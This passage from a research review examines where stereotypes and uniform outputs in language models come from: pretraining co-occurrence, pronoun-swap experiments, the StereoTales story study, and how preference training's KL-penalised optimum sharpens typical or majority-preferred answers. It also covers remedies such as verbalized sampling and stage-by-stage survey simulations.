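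These results fit the account in which pretraining creates the associations and post-training leaves them in place, but they support it less strongly than they seem to. Post-training had barely changed the weights of these small models. The researchers found that the typical weight matrix in Qwen's assistant had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with its counterpart in the base model, so the two models' activations were bound to be nearly interchangeable. The test also measures the probability of prewritten sentences rather than what an assistant says in conversation, and an assistant may retain the link between Italy and laziness without ever calling an Italian lazy.

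The experiment also suggests that part of a model's score on the sentence pairs may not reflect a stereotype about any group. Adding noise to the group word removed only 40% of OLMo's preference for stereotyped sentences about gender (0.096 out of 0.241). Across the three base models and three kinds of bias, the share removed ranged from 40 to 85%. Other words in the sentence, such as pronouns, may explain part of the remainder. But some of the "stereotyped" words may be more likely whichever group the sentence describes. People may, for example, complain about laziness more often than they praise diligence.

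### Changing the training text

Even a careful correlation between a corpus and a model's behaviour can mislead, because a text can link two concepts in several ways. A text that never puts "nurse" near "she" may still have nurses who are called Sarah or wear dresses. If the model learned the association from names, pronoun counts would correlate with its behaviour without causing it. A better test is to change only the pronouns and retrain the model.

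*Pythia* (Biderman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models with saved intermediate checkpoints and a record of exactly which texts each model saw and when. This let the researchers resume training from a checkpoint on the same texts in the same order, but with the gender of the pronouns swapped. The swap reduced the models' preference for pronouns that fit occupational stereotypes on WinoBias, a test in which a model must work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to.

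Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models and found that changing only the starting weights and the order of the training texts moved the CrowS-Pairs score by up to four points. Unless both are held fixed, a drop of two or three points after an intervention could be due to chance.

Changing pronouns throughout a corpus alters both how common "she" is overall and how often it appears near a particular occupation, so the effects of the two can't be separated. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more targeted intervention that swaps pronouns only in documents that mention the occupations in the test. The same procedure could show how much of an association depends on co-occurrence and how much on other clues. Neither design shows that co-occurrence accounts for every stereotype in a model, because pronouns are unusually easy to swap. Replacing "poor" with its opposite in every text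 about a township, for example, would require changing other parts of those texts too.

Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* that further training a pretrained model on just ten altered examples significantly reduced its tendency to favour one gender. This conflicts with Yahia and colleagues' conclusion that effective remedies must intervene during pretraining, but not with their evidence, because ordinary post-training might leave intact an association that targeted training could weaken. The result also shows why a successful remedy is little evidence of where a problem originated, since training on ten sentences can offset a preference learned from billions of others.

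Two further studies compare models with their corpora, and their results differ. In *How far can bias go?* (2024), Thaler and colleagues examined an entire pretraining corpus and found that its imbalances strongly influenced the model's behaviour and that the model amplified them. By the calculation above, a perfectly trained model would copy the imbalance exactly, so pretraining statistics alone cannot explain the amplification.

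The other study, *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026), found that a model's associations often differed from the patterns in its training data. It tested an older model trained on clinical notes from one hospital. Soetan put descriptions such as "Black male" into 98 sentences from the notes and measured how the model filled a blank. Results for other groups differed significantly from those for White men in 32 cases, and in 21 of these the difference ran opposite to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in the notes of Black patients and 7.8 times in those of White patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability when the sentence described a Black woman than when it described a White man.

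Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises inside the model. But the frequencies come from sorting notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, whereas the model learned only from the text, which may not mention race. A closer test would count how often "refused" appears near the word "Black". The model had also learned general English before it saw any clinical notes, so some associations could have come from there. And if the model's differences were unrelated to the frequencies, 21 or more of the 32 would still run the opposite way about 6% of the time. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that models just mirror simple word counts, but not strong evidence that they create stereotypes themselves.

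### The same stereotypes in 23 models

Sentence pairs test only the stereotypes that their writers thought of. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the details that models give characters in stories. The study used 23 recent models from ten companies to generate about 650,000 stories in ten languages, each roughly 200 words long. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion, income level or occupation, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Three language models then recorded 19 attributes of the character in each story, most of which the prompt had left open.

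The researchers looked for attributes that went together more often than they should. Their measure is lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Lift is the same ratio used in the PMI formula, but calculated from a model's stories instead of its training texts. The researchers kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2 (a PMI of 1 bit) and found 1,580 distinct ones. Most were harmless, such as the association of children with being students. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated the associations, and the researchers called one harmful if its median rating was at least 4 on a five-point scale.

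All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash. A quarter of these associations appeared in at least half of the models. Every model placed non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries disproportionately often, and 12 models placed Jewish characters disproportionately often in stories about business, finance or law. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

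The overlap is substantial, but three quarters of the harmful associations appeared in fewer than half of the models. The method may understate the overlap, because it counts a model as lacking any association that falls just short of the threshold.

The associations a model produced depended heavily on the language of the prompt, and about half of the harmful ones appeared in no more than two languages. French, Italian and Dutch stories had many harmful associations in common even though Dutch is from a different language family, which suggests a shared cultural setting. Stories in Spanish and Portuguese were mostly about Latin Americans.

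Le Jeune and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of training text in a language and the number of stereotypes models produce in it. They compared the number of distinct harmful associations in each language with its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and obtained a rank correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.63). English stories had 150 such associations, while Arabic stories had 157 despite Arabic's much smaller share.

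With only ten languages, the comparison could easily miss a real relationship. It is also a poor test of the co-occurrence explanation, because PMI is a ratio. If a group and a trait appear together four times as often as chance would predict, the PMI is 2 bits whether the corpus has a million pages or a billion. The content of the text in each language should matter instead, and Le Jeune and colleagues did not measure it.

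### Why the models overlap

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models have stereotypes in common because of shared pretraining data and similar post-training, but their study was not designed to separate these causes. The models may also share stereotypes because some were trained on text that others generated, or because some associations reflect real patterns in society.

Shared pretraining data is the best-supported explanation for why models have the same associations. Yahia and colleagues found that associations appear early in pretraining, correlate with co-occurrence in the model's own corpus, and persist when the random seed or data source changes. If most large samples of English writing contain the same associations, two companies would produce similar models even if they collected different web pages. But most of this evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters,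 and the training data of the 23 models in StereoTales is unknown.

Post-training could also add new associations, particularly if companies use similar methods and repeat the same patterns in their examples. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that standard methods such as reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. A model can give some groups worse answers without stereotyping them.

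In the English stories in StereoTales, 37% of the characters came from Central or South America and 33% from North America. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that companies had trained their models to represent Latin Americans more often. Many of the Latin American characters were poor immigrants, and many were Christian. Among all the Christian characters, 78% had a low income and 46% were Latin American. The models consequently linked Christianity with little education, although this link seems to come more from the immigrant characters than from the religion. If the researchers' guess is right, an attempt to include more Latin Americans created a stereotype about Christians.

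Developers also increasingly use existing models to prepare training data for new ones. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. This could carry stereotypes from one generation of models to the next, and from one company to another if they train on each other's outputs. But it can't be the original source of the stereotypes, because Pythia 1B's CrowS-Pairs score rose from 43.6% to 55.9% during pretraining on a corpus that predates the spread of chatbots. Training on model outputs might explain why the overlap between models is as large as it is, but none of these experiments measures its contribution.

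Finally, some associations are common because they are true. Poor people do have less education on average, and all 23 models linked low income with basic education. All 23 also linked non-binary people with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish people with finance. The panel in StereoTales judged the first two patterns to be frequent in reality, but not the third. This would fit a mixture of causes, in which real patterns appear in nearly every model and prejudices in fewer. But the panel gave opinions, not statistics, and people who have absorbed a stereotype may believe it is accurate.

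If the overlap between models comes from shared corpora, or from real patterns that those corpora describe, base models from different companies should overlap about as much as their assistants do. If it comes from post-training, the assistants should overlap more than the base models. Running the StereoTales prompts on the base and assistant versions of each open model would test this directly, if the base models can write usable stories.

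### Looking for stereotypes inside the model

If pretraining stores associations in a model, researchers might be able to find and remove them. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried this with three models of eight or nine billion parameters in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*. In one of their questions, a grandfather and a grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable with the phone.

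The researchers first trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it was reading the correct answer or the stereotyped one. The classifiers distinguished the two best in the middle layers, but changing the activations affected the model's answer most in the last layer. The two peaks were 36 to 53% of the model's depth apart.

Next, they used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features. These features often correspond to recognisable topics, and only some are active at any moment. The researchers selected features that responded more strongly to the stereotyped answer than to the alternative. One set included features for pronouns, old age, body weight and mental illness. They then switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in bias on a different test.

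Switching off a feature sometimes reduced the measured bias and sometimes increased it. For Llama-3.1-8B, 62.5% of the effects were reductions with one set of features, but only 43.4% were with another. Removing disability-related features made the model more stereotyped on average with the first set and had almost no average effect with the second. The results evidently depend heavily on how the autoencoder divides up the activations. The method also replaces the original activations with the autoencoder's approximation, so some of the change may come from approximation errors.

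Between 6 and 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, but none had similar effects across categories such as age, gender and disability. This suggests that the models have no general stereotype mechanism that developers could switch off, which is consistent with the models having learned many separate associations from text. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers chose each feature for its response to one category.

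An association inside a model may also have no visible effect. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared a model's activations for sentences by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") with those for sentences by beginners. They used the average difference to find a direction that corresponds to expertise. When users mentioned their race or gender while asking a work question, the activations shifted along this direction, but the difficulty of the model's language hardly changed. The shifts did not always match familiar prejudices. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the expertise score was high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

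To test whether this direction could affect decisions, Fuentes and Mueller pushed the activations along it while models assessed 111 résumés for a job in IT. Pushing towards inexperience lowered the share of candidates that Llama-3-8B would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%. A strong enough push can therefore change the model's decisions, but this does not establish that the much smaller push from naming a race or gender would change who gets a job.

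### Strong associations and varied portrayals

All these experiments test what models associate with a group, not whether their portrayals of that group are too alike. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet compare two sentences, and a model can assign a higher probability to the stereotyped one while spreading most of its probability over thousands of other sentences.

Lift doesn't measure how varied a group is either. Suppose 5% of all the characters in a model's stories are artists, but 20% of the characters from one group are. The group's association with art has a lift of 4, or 2 bits, whatever occupations its other members have. If the other 80% are spread evenly over sixteen occupations, two random members of the group have different occupations 92% of the time. If the other 80% are all teachers, two random members differ only 32% of the time.

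To test whether narrow training text also causes homogeneity bias, researchers would have to compare the variety of a base model's outputs about each group with the variety of its training texts. They could make part of that comparison with the StereoTales data, which include each character's occupation, income and education, by calculating the entropy of these attributes for each group.

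## How post-training narrows what a model says

A base model that has learned its corpus well should produce names, plots and opinions in roughly the proportions found in the corpus, but assistants often don't. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, to invent a random person 10,000 times, and it named more than one in ten of them Astrid.

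Post-training is an obvious possible cause, but most experiments on it measure poems, stories and answers in general. By themselves, these experiments can explain why outputs are similar overall, but not why the similarity differs between groups.

### The goal of preference training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer y a score r(y). They then adjust the language model to maximise

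average of r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to a whole answer, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, usually the SFT model that training started from. The KL divergence, Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) presents several common methods as ways of pursuing this same goal. For example, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model.

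Without the penalty, a model could do no better than to give the highest-scoring answer every time. As Lanchantin and colleagues point out, this holds even if a hundred answers tie for the highest score, because putting all the probability on one of them earns as much reward as spreading it over all hundred. The penalty changes this. At the optimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) is zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1:

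r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β − λ = 0

The constant λ is the same for every answer, so rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β)

At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 2.7 if its reward is 0.1 higher, and by 148 if its reward is 0.5 higher. Two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model. So preference training should not narrow the choice among equally good answers if the reward model scores them equally. Researchers have proposed two reasons why the reward model might score them unequally: raters like familiar text, and raters disagree.

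### Raters who prefer familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe what is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that this produces typicality bias in preference data. They split the reward into the answer's real usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for being typical, which they represent by its probability under a base model:

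r(y) = u(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(u(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and among equally useful answers, post-training shifts probability from the less likely ones to the more likely ones. This is the same calculation as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. When α = β, γ is 2, which changes the probabilities of the Norwegian heroines' names exactly as a temperature of 0.5 did. Because the change is in the model's weights, it remains when the user samples at a temperature of 1.

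To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the answer a base model gave a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

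This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that this preference is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and that one may be both more probable and more helpful.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 per token gives an exponent of 1 + 0.57 / (0.1 × 200), or about 1.03, for a 200-token answer, and 2.14 for a five-token answer. These figures are rough, because the helpfulness ratings and a reward model's scores may be on different scales. But they suggest that typicality bias could sharpen the distribution of short answers, such as names, much more than that of long ones, such as stories.

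### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, which requires no retraining. The user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke every time, whereas the most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list.

In one test, the stories had to begin with the words "Without a goodbye". Three stories from ordinary prompts all opened with a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapsed behind the turntables.

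The researchers also tracked diversity through the training of Tulu 3, an open model family with a released checkpoint for each stage. They had the 70-billion-parameter version continue poems and scored diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, the model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 23.8% with ordinary prompts.

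A post-trained model can therefore still produce much of the variety that it no longer shows by default. But the experiment does not support typicality bias as the main cause. Of the 34.6 points lost, 24.6 were lost during SFT, before the model was trained on raters' preferences. In relative terms, the two stages had similar effects, with each roughly halving the score.

It is also unclear how much the stated probabilities contribute. When people rated the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, the ratings averaged 1.83 for ordinary prompts, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for verbalized sampling, so nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With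 up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

The recovered variety may not match that of the real world. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet generate US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in a pretraining corpus, whereas ordinary prompts mostly produced California and Texas. Matching the corpus is harmless for states, but for nurses, perfectly recovering the base model's distribution would bring back whatever imbalance the corpus contains.

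In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested a version of the method on characters' names, using 44,782 stories from 20 models. The model first wrote a story with placeholders, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. This reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters had the same name by 89% on average. Banning a list of names worked much less well, because the models overused other names instead.

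### How a small majority becomes near certainty

Preference training could narrow outputs even if raters had no taste for the familiar. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show what happens when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer a to answer b. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which links that share to the difference in reward:

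p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(a) − r(b))])

The difference in reward is therefore log[p / (1 − p)]. Putting this into the optimum gives

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

The theorem in Slocum and colleagues' paper, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), implies that training with β = 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If raters prefer one answer 60:40 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1, so the trained model gives the preferred answer 98.3% of the time. In Slocum and colleagues' own example, an 80:20 preference becomes 99.9999%. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

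| Raters who prefer the answer | Model's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Unlike typicality bias, this effect can make a rare answer common. If the reference model gives the preferred answer 10% of the time, a 60:40 preference at β = 0.1 raises that to 86%.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If the 40% misread the question, training works like a majority vote and rightly discards their answer. But if they have different tastes or politics, the answer they prefer almost disappears from the model's output. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably noise.

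Slocum and colleagues trace this narrowing to the KL divergence penalty. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy, which keeps the model's answers plausible under the reference model, minus the entropy of the model's own answers. A single coefficient, β, sets the weight of both terms. They gave the entropy a separate weight so that they could encourage variety without tying the model more closely to the reference.

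They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with ordinary DPO and with this modified version. The DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor were repeatedly about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. The modified version balanced diversity and quality better than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures, which is direct evidence that the form of the penalty matters. But quality fell when they increased the weight on entropy too much, and they got the best results between ordinary DPO and proportional representation.

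The theorem describes the end point of perfect training on one pair of answers. Real training stops earlier, and a reward model has to generalise across many prompts, so actual models may be far less extreme.

Preference training can also reduce variety when neither explanation applies. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment with invented people, a simple program replaced the raters. It gave a reward of 1 to every correctly formatted answer and 0 to the rest. Ordinary DPO still made the people less varied, although in theory the names should have kept their original proportions because none had an advantage. The effect was stronger when the model trained on its own latest outputs, since any loss of variety then also narrows the next batch of training examples. When the researchers instead chose rare names, towns or jobs as the preferred examples and common ones as the rejected examples,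 variety rose above that of the original model.

### Which stage loses the variety

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested where the narrowing happens by collecting ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. For Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions in the base model and 28.5% in the assistant. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58.

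Qwen's developers did not release a checkpoint between SFT and preference training, so Liu used two other model families to separate the stages.

| Model family | Measure | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7B) | Questions with one group | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr (7B) | Average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | Questions with one group | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
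| Tulu 3 (8B) | Average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, drives the collapse, but the table supports this only weakly. Zephyr's rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions, and the average number of groups fell about equally in both stages. In Tulu 3, variety fell during SFT and partly recovered afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in the larger Tulu 3 model, whose poems lost variety in both stages. The stage responsible seems to depend on the model, the task and the measure.

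Both families used β = 0.1 in preference training. At that value, the theorem predicts that a model will almost always give the preferred answer wherever raters have a clear preference, yet Zephyr still averaged eight different groups in ten answers. So β alone does not reliably predict how much variety a model will lose.

Liu also tested whether the sampling settings caused the uniformity. At the default temperature of 1, 28.5% of the questions had a single group. Nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, gave 33.5% when it kept 90% of the probability and 30.0% when it kept 95%, and a temperature of 0.7 also gave 30.0%. Liu takes the lack of improvement over the default as evidence that the uniformity is in the model's learned distribution, but all three alternatives concentrate the probabilities further, so nobody would expect them to increase variety. A smaller test, with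 five answers to each of 50 questions, is more informative because it included a temperature above the default. The share with a single group fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5, so a high temperature helped but left much of the uniformity in place.

The length of the answers mattered more. On 50 questions, the share whose answers all fell into one group was 32% when Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens, 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Some of this drop occurs because longer answers have more room to differ in wording. The base model stayed near zero at every length, so a real difference remains, but the headline figure of 28.5% applies only to very short answers. It also isn't obvious that the lost variety was worth keeping. When the question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, it is fine for all ten answers to say that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body.

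The format of a conversation may also contribute. Assistants learn to answer inside a template, with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers themselves make open-ended outputs more alike, even at high sampling temperatures.

### Fine-tuning can err in either direction

SFT need not make a model too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. It is 1 minus the probability of differentiation that Lee and Lai used. If p is the human distribution, q the model's, and b the model's average error over many training runs, then

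average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

The variance and the squared error can only make the model more uniform than people. The last term can be negative and outweigh them.

Suppose people split 50:50 on a question, so two people's answers match half the time. A model trained on a small sample might learn a 70:30 split or, with equal probability, 30:70. These models are right on average, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, which is too often. Now suppose people split 90:10, so their answers match 82% of the time, and a model that started from an even split has only reached 70:30. Its answers also match 58% of the time, but here that makes them too varied.

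Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small instruction-tuned models, using real answers to three large social surveys. Each prompt named a demographic group and a question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical collision probabilities of 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised its ratio to as much as 2.22 on the American General Social Survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had a median collision probability, over questions and groups, within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

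Two of the models initially produced more varied solutions to programming problems than people did, and two produced less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level of variety.

These results make it unlikely that SFT inherently narrows outputs. SFT moves the variety of a model's outputs towards that of its training examples, and the examples here came from thousands of people. The examples used to train an assistant may come from a few writers following the same guidelines, or from another model. The large drop in variety that Zhang and colleagues saw after SFT could therefore reflect narrow training examples, but they did not measure how varied those examples were.

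More comparisons from the same kind of raters should correct the errors that come from a small sample, but would not correct typicality bias or the inflation of majority preferences. Both are part of the optimum of preference training, so more data would only bring the model closer to them.

### A lighthouse keeper called Elias

Few companies publish their post-training data, so it is difficult to count the examples behind a repeated output. Hamilton and Mimno could count them for OLMo 3, an open model and one of the four that wrote their 20,000 stories. Just over half of those stories contained "lighthouse", and 26.5% contained "Elias". The researchers compared how many times per million words such words occur in the stories, contemporary novels and the fiction in OLMo 3's training data.

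| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training fiction than in novels or pretraining fiction, which suggests that the pattern entered during post-training. But they are rare even in the post-training fiction. Of its 78,958 stories, only 3,053 (less than 4%) contained any of the eleven words found in most of the models' stories. That count includes any story that mentions a baker or a mayor, so the number about a lighthouse keeper must be smaller. Most of the other stories were fan fiction, crude humour and the like.

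Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this as tracing the pattern all the way to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno are more careful. They found examples that could have taught the model the pattern, but concluded that the number of examples can't explain why the pattern dominates. A model that copied its post-training stories in proportion to how often they appear would write about Pokémon far more often than about Elias.

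Something must have favoured these few examples over the rest. At least one of the words appeared in 3.0% of stories in the SFT data, 8.0% of those among the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% of those in the final stage of reinforcement learning. This rise is consistent with a preference for such stories, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not have taught the model to favour lighthouses. The researchers suggest that training steered the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving harmless stories about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers.

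The majority theorem shows that a modest preference among raters might be enough to cause this. Suppose a reference model writes such stories 4% of the time, and raters prefer them to the alternatives in 63% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would write them about 89% of the time. Unless the base model already tends to respond to "Write a story" with a story that includes a lighthouse, typicality bias is a less natural explanation, because these words are rare in ordinary fiction.

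Nobody has yet tested these explanations by retraining the model. Removing the 3,053 stories from OLMo 3's post-training data would show whether the model would still write about Elias without them. Keeping the stories but changing which answers count as preferred would show whether the preferences made him so common.

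## Whether post-training narrows some groups more than others

Post-training can explain homogeneity bias only if it reduces variety more for some groups than for others. Researchers can check this by measuring the variety in a base model's output about each group, then measuring it again after each later training stage.

### One model, stage by stage

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Rojin Ziaei tested Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints built from it. Each model answered as real World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries. Each prompt described one respondent in about sixty words (for example, a 68-year-old Catholic man in Australia with traditional values who generally trusts others) and asked for that person's answer to one of six questions as a single number. Ziaei collected about 10,000 answers from each model.

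For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, the same ratio Zhong and colleagues use. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people differ from each other as much as the real ones do, and a ratio above 1 means they differ more. The table shows the average ratio for five Western countries (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and for seven others (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). The last column gives the share of respondents whose exact answer the model predicted.

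| Stage | Western | Non-Western | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After SFT | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| After final reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |
| DPO checkpoint, trained further on the survey | 0.76 | 0.33 | 57.9% |

SFT removed a third of the spread for the Western countries and almost two thirds for the others. The later stages of ordinary post-training changed little, but training on the survey itself then widened the gap between the two groups. The gap after SFT is too large to be due to which questions and countries Ziaei averaged, since the 95% intervals, 0.63 to 1.01 for the Western countries and 0.31 to 0.56 for the others, don't overlap.

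Sharpening the model's probabilities cannot by itself explain this loss. Ziaei always took the model's most likely answer, so all the spread comes from differences between the descriptions. Sharpening would not change which answer is most likely, so the spread could shrink only if the most likely answer changed for many of the people described.

A ratio of 1 is also the wrong target for this procedure, because people who fit the same description still disagree, and a model that gives one answer per description can't reproduce that disagreement. Ziaei estimated from the full survey data that a model that perfectly predicted the average answer for each description would have a ratio of about 0.31. The base model's 1.22 is far above this, so its answers must have varied with details that have little to do with how people answer. It also predicted fewer exact answers than a rule that always picks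 the most common answer to each question (52.6%). The base model's equal spread therefore doesn't mean that it had learned as much about Nigerians as about Australians. Its answers for both may have been guesses, although its overall distribution of answers was closer to the human one than that of any other model tested.

The survey-trained model made its Australians differ too much, and its Nigerians too little, for the descriptions it was given. Its ratio was 0.79 for Australia, where the descriptions supported only 0.35, and 0.11 for Nigeria, where they supported 0.31.

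The comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT, because the prompt format changed at the same step where the gap opened. The base model received a plain document to complete, while all the later checkpoints received a chat prompt telling them to answer exactly as the person would. All the prompts were in English, although many respondents had answered in other languages. The trajectory covers only one base model and six questions.

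Other companies' models have a similar gap. The ratio was 0.20 to 0.43 higher for Western countries in every post-trained model outside the Qwen 3.5 9B family, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ziaei had no base versions of most of these models, so those gaps could have arisen before post-training. Post-trained models don't always have a large gap. Qwen 3.5 9B had one of at most 0.08, and none after SFT on the survey (0.68 for both groups).

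How the prompt asks for an answer also affects how varied the answers are. Ziaei had GPT-4o state a probability for each possible answer, then drew one answer per respondent from those probabilities. The ratio rose from 0.77 to 1.32 for Western countries and from 0.49 to 1.35 for the others. This closed the gap, but the answers were now too varied everywhere, and the share of exact answers fell from 51.2% to 39.5%. GPT-4o can evidently produce varied answers for non-Western countries, but this doesn't show that the answers reflect how people there disagree, because vague guesses would be equally varied for every country.

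### How many attributes a model uses

A model could also lose variety by ignoring part of a description. If "Black" has no effect in a prompt about a Black Republican, the model will give Black and White Republicans the same opinions. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested this with fifteen rounds of an American opinion survey. Eight models estimated how 1,000 people with one, two or three stated attributes would answer each question, and the paper compared these estimates with the answers of every real subgroup that had at least 20 members.

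They used the models' errors to trace which attributes affected the simulated answers. Each error is a list of the differences between the simulated and real shares for each answer. Let e_A be the error for a profile with only attribute A, e_B the error for one with only B, and e_AB the error for one with both. In real people, the effects of two attributes on opinion roughly add up, so if a model used both attributes, e_AB should point in the direction of e_A + e_B. If it ignored one, e_AB should match the error for the other.

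In 75 to 81% of comparisons, depending on the model, e_AB was closer to one of the single errors than to the sum. These figures can't be compared with 50%, because the single errors have two chances to win. The researchers therefore built artificial cases with a known answer and added the noise they had measured between repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini. A single error won 40.3% of the time when the model combined both attributes perfectly, and 84.3% when it dropped one. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78.4%, which puts it

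(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

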